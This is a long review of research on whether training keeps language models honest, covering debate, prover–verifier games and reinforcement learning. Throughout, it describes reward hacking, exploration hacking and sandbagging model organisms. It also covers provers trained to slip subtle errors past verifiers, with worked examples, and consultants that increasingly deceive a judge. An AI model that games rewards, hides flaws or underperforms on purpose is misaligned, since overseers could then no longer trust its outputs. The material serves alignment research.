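# How honesty changes over long training runs: evidence from debate, prover–verifier games and reinforcement learning

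## What honesty means in training experiments, and how long a run is

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model can earn reward from scoring mistakes, for instance by making a wrong answer look right. Several proposals for overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers therefore try to arrange the scoring so that honesty earns the most reward. Whether a model becomes honest and stays honest depends on how training unfolds, which researchers have followed in a modest number of runs, most of them short.

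### Reinforcement learning on a language model

The model being trained is called the policy, and it turns an input (the prompt) into probabilities over possible outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard training loop. The policy writes a complete answer to a prompt, and a scorer gives the answer a number, the reward. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer may be a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or a program that checks the final result. A judge is any model or person whose verdict becomes reward. It is called a "verifier" in work on prover–verifier games and a "grader" in work on reinforcement learning for tasks.

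A step is one adjustment of the model's weights. A round is a whole phase of training, after which the developers update the judge or the data and start another. During training they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so researchers can later test how it behaved at step 200 as well as at the end.

The reward is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way they did not intend, such as writing code that special-cases the tests. Overoptimization is the stage at which the measured reward still rises while the quality it stands for falls. As a brake, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy π maximizes

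average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL distance (after Kullback and Leibler) is an average over the answers the policy now writes: for each one, take the logarithm of its present probability divided by its probability under π₀. Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, and training moves the odds from 50–50 to 90–10. The KL distance is then about 0.37. It is 0.37 whether the favored reply is the true one or the false one.

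Three algorithms recur in the experiments. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how far each update can shift the policy and uses an extra network to predict the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each answer with others the policy generated for the same prompt. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, and widens the gap in probability between them.

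### Why an oversight game should favor honesty

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI debaters against each other in a zero-sum game. Each debater answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge need not have thought of passports, because each debater has a reason to raise any serious problem with the other's answer.

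The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, honesty should be a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. If one of two honest debaters lies, the other can refute the lie more easily than the liar can defend it, so the judge sees the refutation and the liar loses. Two liars are not in equilibrium, since either would gain by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues treated the claim about lying as something to test in each setting, and separately hoped that training would be stable around the equilibrium. They also described how training might fail. The debaters learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest fluctuation. A researcher who tested honesty only once, during the honest phase, would miss this failure.

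Game theory gives some reason to take the worry seriously. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) studies a standard family of learning rules in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the equilibrium requires both players to mix all their available strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, their strategies do not settle there but keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started. The existence of an equilibrium therefore does not guarantee that learning will converge to it. The theorem does not predict cycling for a debate in which deception is never advantageous, because that debate would have a different kind of equilibrium.

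Prover–verifier games, in which a strong model writes solutions for a weaker one to check, have a similar gap between what is proved and what training is guaranteed to achieve. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved that, for provers of unrestricted ability, an equilibrium of their game corresponds to a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and never accepts a false one. They note that they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

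How much can hang on this step is plain from a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
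2. At such an equilibrium the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate does not drift past a set limit during deployment.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

The second claim applies only if the first holds, and the evidence for the first is thin. Developers could observe that further training brings diminishing returns, and check that the outputs look roughly reasonable. But reward also levels off when training gets stuck in a poor local optimum, or when a model avoids trying high-scoring strategies so that training never reinforces them (exploration hacking). Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule out exploration hacking, and they judge that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques. Their third claim makes the length of the run matter more, because the plan is to keep training the agent by debate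 throughout deployment. That run has no fixed end, so evidence that honesty held for a few hundred steps covers only its beginning.

The protocol they had in mind was prover–estimator debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to counter a known trick, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can locate the flaw. The prover offers subclaims, the estimator assigns each a probability, and the prover must then show that some probability is wrong. This lets an honest estimator win on average with computation comparable to its opponent's. An honest prover can count on winning only if its arguments survive small changes in those probabilities. The researchers had to redefine this stability condition after an error was found in an earlier version of the main theorem.

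### Honesty, and whether anyone can observe it

*Representation Engineering* (2023) calls a model honest if it asserts what it believes, and truthful if it asserts only what is true. A model can therefore be honest while repeating a falsehood it believes, or dishonest while stating a fact it believes is false.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned the definition into a test. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. A model's belief is the answer it gives to neutral questions, provided that it gives the same answer when asked again. One fact it tests is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The researchers first put the model in a situation where a false statement about the fact would serve some other goal, then ask about the fact several times without pressure and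 compare the replies. This comparison can be made without settling whether language models really believe anything, which remains in dispute.

Judging a model's honesty by its beliefs requires those beliefs to stay fixed, but training can change them. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat it by reflex, without any underlying belief. They surveyed seven families of "model organisms", models deliberately trained to behave badly so that researchers can study the behavior, and found limited evidence that these models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They then built 13 of their own whose written reasoning states the hidden belief, and tested four lie detectors on them. The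 three that use internal activations or output probabilities reached a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The fourth, a judge that reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs appeared there.

Nobody can yet determine a model's beliefs at every checkpoint and compare them with its statements, so training experiments measure something close to honesty instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what a model takes to be true.

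### What experiments count instead

The most common proxy for honesty is answer accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers. That definition suits a safety case, because a false research result does damage whether or not its author believed it. But accuracy is an unreliable measure of honesty because it also depends on what the model knows. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate is 9% and says so is being honest, and training that only teaches it the right figure will raise its accuracy without making it more honest.

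Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge reaches the right verdict after reading what the models wrote. In the one experiment in the original debate paper, agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Judge accuracy is a weak measure of either debater's honesty, however. A debater who lies clumsily will raise it, because clumsy lies are easy to catch.

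Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as how easily a weaker checker can tell whether a solution is right, regardless of how the prover reasoned. A model could recall the answer from a similar problem and then write a tidy derivation ending in that number. The solution would be easy to check but misleading about where the answer came from.

The second matter, faithfulness, is how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Faithful reasoning can still lead to a lie. One of Cooney and colleagues' models was trained to believe that the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it notes this in its reasoning and picks the feminine forms. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information.

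A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement given as fact, whether or not the model represents it as false. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than reporting a false belief. Such an answer is hardly a lie, but it isn't a sincere report either. Another of the 2026 model organisms deliberately invents plausible academic citations about AI safety and denies doing so. Its references may look the same as those of a model that doesn't know the literature, and a hallucination rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

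Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It is hard to identify because a model can also agree with a user for innocent reasons. If a user insists that new evidence has overturned some fact and the model gives way, it may be flattering the user, or it may have taken the remark as information. Ren and colleagues excluded such prompts from their benchmark because they can change what the model believes.

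Finally, some experiments count deceptive acts, such as falsely reporting work as done or deliberately underperforming. These counts include only the deception that the observer can recognize. One model organism does badly on mathematics questions in English but performs normally in any other language, so someone who tested it only in English would conclude that it was weak at mathematics. The measured rate of deception can also fall without the model becoming more honest. Under MASK scoring, an evasive reply is not a lie, so a model that learned to evade questions would appear more honest.

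### Curves within a run, and the length of a run

A within-run curve repeats one of these measurements on successive checkpoints of a single training run. Much of the published evidence instead compares different finished models. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models from five families and found that accuracy rose with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). This doesn't show that more training makes a model less honest, because the models came from different makers and differed in their data and fine-tuning as well as in size. The researchers think design choices and fine-tuning account for much of the variation in honesty. Comparing checkpoints from one run holds most of those differences fixed, but if the judge changes between rounds and also supplies the measurement, a falling score may reflect only a stricter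 judge.

The length of a run is hard to state because experimenters give it in steps, rounds, KL distance or compute, and these measures do not convert into one another.

- A step may process a handful of prompts or thousands. The language-model runs in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used batches of 16, and a hundred such steps are a much smaller dose of training than a hundred steps on batches of a thousand.
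- A round contains however many steps the experimenters chose to take before renewing the judge or the data. "Four rounds" on its own gives no idea of how hard anyone optimized in each.
- Compute, the number of arithmetic operations, grows with the size of the model and the length of its answers. A large model can use more of it in ten steps than a small one does in a thousand.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) concluded that KL distance should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. It is a natural candidate for a common measure because it records how far the policy has moved rather than how much work went into moving it. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the run about quadrupled it. With best-of-n sampling, which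 draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, the distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for a thousand answers and about 10 for sixty thousand. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance to achieve a comparable gain in reward. They also pointed out that a very small but well-targeted change to a policy can alter its behavior substantially.

Even in two runs of the same method, "KL distance" may refer to different quantities. The original version of GRPO measures KL distance to a fixed reference model, such as the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began. The controlled GRPO experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* measure it to the recent snapshot of the policy that generated the current batch of answers. The distance to this snapshot can stay small at every step while the policy moves far from its starting point.

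## Helpful and sneaky provers over successive verifier rounds

When a model trains against a fixed judge, it can keep earning reward from any mistake the judge makes until the run ends. A prover–verifier game shortens this period by retraining the judge, called the verifier, between rounds on the answers that fooled it. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI ran several rounds of this game on grade-school mathematics, using language models from the GPT-4 family. They tracked the prover's accuracy within each round and tested how hard each new verifier was to fool.

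### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these games using small neural networks and yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for the right answer, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers "yes", even when the right answer is "no". The aim is a verifier that is complete and sound, two terms from the theory of interactive proofs. Complete means that some prover can always convince it to answer "yes" when that is the right answer, and sound means that no prover can when the right answer is "no".

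The order of play matters because a verifier that moves second can adapt to anything the prover's messages reveal. A prover that must fix its strategy first therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier instead fixes its strategy first, before it sees the question, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a blue plus sign, but could process only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus. When there was no plus, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected them.

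A verifier can be accurate during training without being sound, because it may rely on a "tell", an incidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the true answer. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier scored a perfect 1.0 for resisting false proofs, while a verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover scored 0.0. The researchers also warned that a system deployed before the game reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly.

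### How a round works

In the OpenAI version, the prover has to find the answer as well as defend it. Completeness now means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover from the same model family could write. Neural networks achieve neither perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and few wrong ones, even when a prover is optimizing against it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that other researchers use "legibility" for different things, including whether a person can read and follow the text.

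In each round, the verifier first trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score the correct one above the wrong one. The solutions come from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The prover then trains against this verifier using PPO, on the half of the problems not used to train the verifier.

The prover is a single model with two prompts. One asks it to explain the solution clearly, and the other also tells it to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out. The verifier scores one solution at a time, much as in consultancy, where a judge hears a single adviser who may be arguing for a wrong answer. After each round, both models return to their original weights, and only the verifier's training data carries over.

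The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch of solutions to that problem. Let c be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and let h be 1 in the helpful role and 0 in the sneaky role. Then

reward = (2c − 1) × (2h − 1) × V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise.

The two brackets multiply to +1 when the answer suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and to −1 when it does not. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier's scores average 0.6:

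| Solution | Final answer | Score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1.6 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | wrong | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| C | correct | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| D | wrong | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, solution C is correct but earns less than B, which is wrong. The theorem linking the game's equilibria to completeness and soundness instead assumes that any solution suited to the prover's role earns more than any that is not. Kirchner and colleagues departed from this assumption because training converged better in practice when the reward put convincingness first.

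### Inside a round, and from one round to the next

In the run plotted in most detail, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Within every round, both the helpful and sneaky provers became steadily more convincing to the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose during the round, then fell partway back near the end. The sneaky prover gave some correct answers at first, and in each successive round it took more steps for its accuracy to fall below 10%. In the first few rounds, it eventually found wrong solutions that the verifier scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

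The late dip in the helpful prover's accuracy looks more like a decline in honesty than any other part of these curves. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that it may occur because the same network is also learning to write wrong solutions under the sneaky prompt. If so, training the model to deceive on request made it somewhat less reliable even when it wasn't asked to deceive. Training a helpful prover without the sneaky role would test that explanation.

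The errors in the wrong solutions also became much smaller by round 3. One high-scoring solution from early in round 1 discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculates about the seller's relatives before giving the answer "40%". In a round 3 problem about painting 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon, the sneaky solution sets up the right division but gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This raises the number of gallons to buy from three to four, and the rest of the working follows from that.

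OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives two example solutions to one problem. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The round 1 solution finds Shawna's age correctly but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36, an error that checking the arithmetic would catch. The round 3 solution takes Shawna's age to be 3 × 5 instead of 3 × 3, which checking the arithmetic would miss because every calculation is correct.

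To measure the trend, the researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of the wrong solutions. The average rating rose from round to round, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. GPT-4 could still find the flaw, but more of the surrounding text was sound.

### Attacking the verifier with new provers

The sneaky prover's growing difficulty might have been another side effect of sharing weights with the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers only to fool the verifier from a given round, using three rewards and up to 8,000 steps. For two of the rewards, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and those wrong answers scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the third, which was based on the verifier's score alone, an attack counted as successful when accuracy fell below 20%.

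The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and the verifier's size made a large difference:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| One thousandth | Two of the three attacks found exploits until round 4 |
| One hundredth | No attack found an exploit after round 0 |
| Equal | No growth in robustness; accurate provers, poor legibility |

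With the smallest verifier, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define some useful concepts, then calculated people's ages in dollars. A verifier that weak may be unable to check mathematics. At the other extreme, a prover that closely resembles its verifier may more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either failure.

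"No exploit" here means that three kinds of attack failed within 8,000 steps. Soundness is a claim about every prover in the family, which is not simple to test. Still, a trained attacker is a much harder test than a prompted one. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), researchers only prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to hard science questions before the smaller Haiku 4.5. Sonnet succeeded in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when the prompt mentioned that the verifier was a smaller model. These figures cover two prompts and no optimization, so they give little idea of what attacks several thousand steps of training would produce.

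### When the reward changes

The steady growth in robustness depended on the reward. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first. Under it, a solution that suits the prover's role earns the verifier's score, and any other solution earns a fixed penalty. This version fits the theorem better but trained worse. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and did not start rising until round 5.

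Their explanation involves the problem of tells. They trained a very small classifier to guess which role had written a solution. Under the correctness-first reward, it could do so easily throughout training, so the verifier could score well by recognizing the sneaky prover's style without learning to check mathematics. Under the signed reward, the classifier was almost perfect at the end of the first round but close to chance throughout the last, so the verifier could no longer rely on style.

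Another variant removes the helpful and sneaky roles. In "iterative Goodharting", named after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, the prover's only reward is the verifier's score. Each round is ordinary overoptimization against the current verifier, and it continues until accuracy falls below 20%. The verifier then retrains on correct and incorrect solutions from every stage of that decline before the next round begins.

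This run may be the most informative of the set about whether honesty lasts, because its reward did not favor wrong answers. The prover was rewarded for being convincing, and it moved from mostly correct solutions to mostly wrong ones that scored well. This collapse generally took longer to appear in later rounds, though with a verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute, it sometimes came sooner than before. Among verifiers up to a hundredth of the prover's size, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could train for 8,000 steps without collapsing. The resulting verifiers were not always more robust to the other two rewards, so a verifier trained to resist one kind of gaming can remain vulnerable to others.

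Later experiments support updating the verifier during training. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), the verifier's error rate rose when it was frozen while the model it checked kept improving, and fell when the two were updated together. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes a search for programs that a learned verifier would overrate. Against a frozen verifier, the search settled into an exploit within about 15 steps, and the programs' true quality stayed at 0.178. Correcting the verifier against real outcomes each round raised quality to 0.297 after 250 steps, and it was still climbing. With a fully sound verifier, quality reached 0.869, so most of the gap between the frozen and sound verifiers came from flaws the learned verifier was too weak to detect.

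### Correct answers that people could not check

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover with no verifier, rewarding it only when a program confirmed the final answer. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. At around 8,000 steps, accuracy dropped sharply as solutions reached the length limit.

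The researchers then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgments. People checked the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions the model wrote after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of training for correctness alone. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on these later solutions.

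Solutions from the helpful prover became easier to check over the rounds, and by the end people could judge their correctness as accurately as they had judged that of the starting model's solutions. But accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when the model was trained for correctness alone, a shortfall known as the legibility tax. The comparison may overstate this tax, because the researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training at an earlier checkpoint that was less accurate but more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose one.

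The evidence is weaker for the abstract's claim that human accuracy falls over the course of training when people check the sneaky prover's work. That result comes from an earlier pilot with 10 people and a one-minute limit, and the researchers themselves describe the pilot as potentially flawed. Participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so any effect of training can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. Fatigue alone could have produced the decline, while practice would have made the measured decline smaller than the true one. The finding that iterative Goodharting did not make solutions easier for people to judge comes from the same pilot.

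### What the curves measure

The provers' weights went back to their starting values after every round, so each prover trained for only one round. The experiment was therefore five fairly short runs against increasingly strong verifiers, and effects that might build up over a single run of the same total length could not appear.

The rounds were also short by design. In the main run, each round stopped once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. The helpful prover's accuracy was slipping at roughly that point, and the curves don't show whether it would have recovered or kept falling. Some other runs had a fixed length of 4,000 or 8,000 steps, and Kirchner and colleagues saw no qualitative difference.

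According to OpenAI, training as a whole ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier. This is a reasonable practical rule, but it relies on one opponent's failure as evidence that the verifier is strong, and a sneaky prover can also fail because its own training got stuck.

Neither role lets the model choose whether to be honest. The prompt tells the sneaky prover to deceive, and its reward favors wrong answers. The helpful prover earns reward only for answers that match an answer key. The rising curves therefore show a verifier becoming sounder against provers that try to fool it, but not whether a model that starts out honest stays honest when lying would earn more reward. Iterative Goodharting comes closer to that situation, but it tracked accuracy rather than honesty.

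The method is also limited because both phases of training require solutions already labeled as right or wrong, yet it is meant for problems whose solutions people cannot easily judge. On questions without known answers, it would depend on behavior learned from grade-school mathematics carrying over. The experiment used only one dataset and did not test this.

### Separating the answer from its explanation

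If the legibility tax arises because one model must both find the answer and write it up for a weak reader, the two jobs can go to different models. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's output so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role, while in its sneaky role it receives the true answer and must argue for a different one. "Faithful" refers only to the final answer, not to the reasoning.

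The solver and translator were both Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, up from 9.6% for the untrained model. After translation, 56.9% of the answers were right. The researchers' own version of the older single-prover game reached 22.3%.

That last comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. By Kim and Lee's account, the original OpenAI run reached about 60% accuracy where correctness-only training reached 80%, a far smaller drop than in their reproduction. They had changed the training algorithm, the verifier's loss and the models, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed things up. They also acknowledge that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which alone could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

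The reproduction did confirm one feature of the original curves, the decline in the helpful prover's accuracy that begins partway through a round. Kim and Lee stopped this game at round 4, when the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores within eight passes through the data. The decoupled game ran for eight rounds, and they plot the first two. In those, the faithful translator's agreement with the solver approached 100%, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed in the second round than in the first.

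There was no human test, so we don't know whether people find the translations easier to check. The published samples give some reason for doubt. One problem states that a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. The faithful translator's round 8 solution gives the 42, works out that today's figure is 126, and then states the answer as 168. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps and ends with 126. The faithful solution is short and correct, but it leaves out the addition that separates it from the false one, so the reader has to supply it.

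Decoupling also makes honesty depend on the verifier. The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on those a translator that does its job perfectly presents a false answer as a worked solution. The practical reward penalizes the translator for being especially convincing in such cases, but the translator cannot disagree with the solver, so the false answer is caught only if the verifier rejects it.

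### Other games over several rounds

Two other experiments trained deceivers and checkers together over more than one round, and both had problems that do not appear in the OpenAI curves. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this without a helpful prover. It trained a "sneaky generator" to corrupt single steps of correct solutions and a critic to detect the errors, both starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The critic's average score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round.

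A second round that paired the new generator with the new critic lowered the score to 72.0%. The generator was winning only 13.2% of the time, and Chen and colleagues think the critic had too little to learn from such a one-sided game. When they instead paired the generator with the older critic, against which it won about a third of the time, the second round brought the score to 77.7%. More rounds therefore don't necessarily improve a verifier, and one that is well ahead of its opponent can get worse with further training. OpenAI treats a sneaky prover's lack of success as a sign that training is complete, but it is also a sign that the verifier is no longer learning from the game.

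*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) reports eight rounds of training on a harder task, checking whether Python programs meet their specifications. The faulty programs contained small bugs, typically an edit of about seven characters. GPT-4o models were the provers and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. As in the OpenAI experiment, the models were retrained from scratch each round on all the data collected so far. The best protocols let the verifier question one or two provers over several turns, and improved its accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

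The verifier drifted toward rejecting nearly everything in two of the set-ups: when it worked alone, and in debate, where one prover argues for the program and another against it. The training data included only transcripts in which the verifier had judged correctly. If a verifier began by rejecting too often, most of its correct judgments were rejections, so each round trained it to reject more. Such a verifier is hard to fool but of little use, because it also rejects correct programs. Debate may have made the bias worse, since pointing to one bug is easier than showing that a program has none. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true label during training, the drift largely disappeared and debate improved.

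## Debaters trained by self-play on reading comprehension

Debate relies on an opponent to expose false arguments, so in principle the judge can stay fixed, whereas prover–verifier games retrain it between rounds. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained small language models to win debates about short stories. The judge became four percentage points more accurate over the run, the first clear gain from this kind of training.

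### A story the judge cannot read

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories more than 10,000 tokens (word fragments) long. One debater must defend the correct answer, and the other the wrong answer that human annotators marked as the best distractor. One debate is about whether a family is traveling as missionaries or to make money. Both debaters can read the story. The judge sees only the question and the speeches, but a program marks each quotation as genuine or not.

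Each debater writes an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge reads all four speeches, picks an answer and gives its confidence.

The debaters are copies of Llama3-8B, and the judge is a version of GPT-4-Turbo, a far more capable model. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts on earlier transcripts. Without this fine-tuning, it was overconfident and agreed 72% of the time with a lone persuader that was right only half the time. The judge then stayed fixed and never trained on these debaters' speeches.

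### Learning from the judge's confidence

The debaters first learned the format by imitating 2,574 speeches from earlier debates. They then trained on their own debates with a modified DPO that also uses how strongly the judge preferred one speech to the other.

To produce pairs of speeches, the model debates a copy of itself, and one side writes two alternatives at each turn. Two openings, each followed by two second speeches, make four complete debates. A speech's score is the judge's final confidence in that side, averaged over the debates that contain the speech. For alternatives with scores C₀ and C₁, the target probability of preferring the first is

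P = σ(7 × (C₀ − C₁)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the four debates end with confidences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The first two share an opening, which scores their average, 0.7. The last two share another, which scores 0.4, so P is about 0.89. Training moves the model's relative preference for the higher-scoring opening toward 0.89, whereas standard DPO would push it toward 1. The reward does not depend on which answer to the question is correct.

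This training had two iterations, each adding 7,512 pairs drawn from 1,252 questions. The second iteration restarted from the model that had only imitated speeches and used the pairs from both iterations. One pass through the combined data takes about 470 batches of 32 pairs. All the main results come from checkpoints of the second iteration, so they show change within a single training run, with the same judge throughout.

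The run still puts less pressure on the judge than one might expect given the judge's fixed weights. All the debates in the training data were written by two earlier models, the imitator and the model from the first iteration. If a later checkpoint found a new way to fool the judge, it had no chance to use it during training and be rewarded.

### Skill and judge accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues measured skill with a tournament between checkpoints. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and a checkpoint won if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50%. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, then into each checkpoint's chance of beating an average entrant. That chance rose from 31% for the imitator to 67% for the final model, which beat the imitator 82.5% of the time.

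Judge accuracy is measured in separate debates in which each checkpoint faces a copy of itself. Plotting it against skill is useful because skill can be measured from wins, without an answer key. Developers could therefore keep training debaters to win on questions that no one can answer, and they would want to know whether this made the verdicts better or worse. A trick that works equally well for true and false answers helps a debater beat weaker opponents but leaves accuracy flat when both sides use it. Accuracy rises only if the new skill helps the side arguing for the true answer more than the other side.

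On 433 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose by four points as the debaters became more skilled, a gain very unlikely to be chance (p < 10⁻⁶). The trend appeared on both easy and hard questions. A question counted as hard if the imitator would have picked the wrong side when allowed to choose. Across all checkpoints, the judge was right on 82.5% of easy questions and 65.7% of hard ones.

### Persuading without an opponent

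For comparison, the researchers trained a consultant, a single model that argues for an assigned answer and earns reward when the judge believes it. This is a rough stand-in for training on human approval, in a bad case where the model is wrong half the time. They then tested the same consultant in three formats:

| Format | What the judge reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
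| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore comes from letting the judge hear both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other add little. But the judge's accuracy did not rise with the consultant's skill in any of the three consultancy formats.

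The consultant probably deceived the judge more often as training went on, even though the judge's accuracy stayed flat. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time at the start and about 50% at the end. If accuracy stayed near its average of 68% during this period, the judge must have gone from accepting roughly 18% of the false answers to accepting 32%. It also accepted more of the true answers, which offset the additional errors.

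A one-turn version of the experiment isolates the effect of training against an opponent. When the models give only opening speeches, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. The judge did about equally well with both at the start of training. In the second half, it did better with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, although the difference from the last consultancy checkpoint was not significant.

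### What the speeches became

The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitator did. The consultant quoted 70% less, though this trend was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech repeated its first speech. In one published transcript, the trained consultant's second speech copies its first word for word, despite an instruction to present new material. The consultant also puts its quotations in ordinary quotation marks, without the tags that would let the judge see whether they were genuine.

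The debaters' skills also carried over better than the consultants' to a judge they had not trained against. The correlation between win rates under the original judge and under an untrained GPT-4o was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned more about exploiting the original judge's particular weaknesses.

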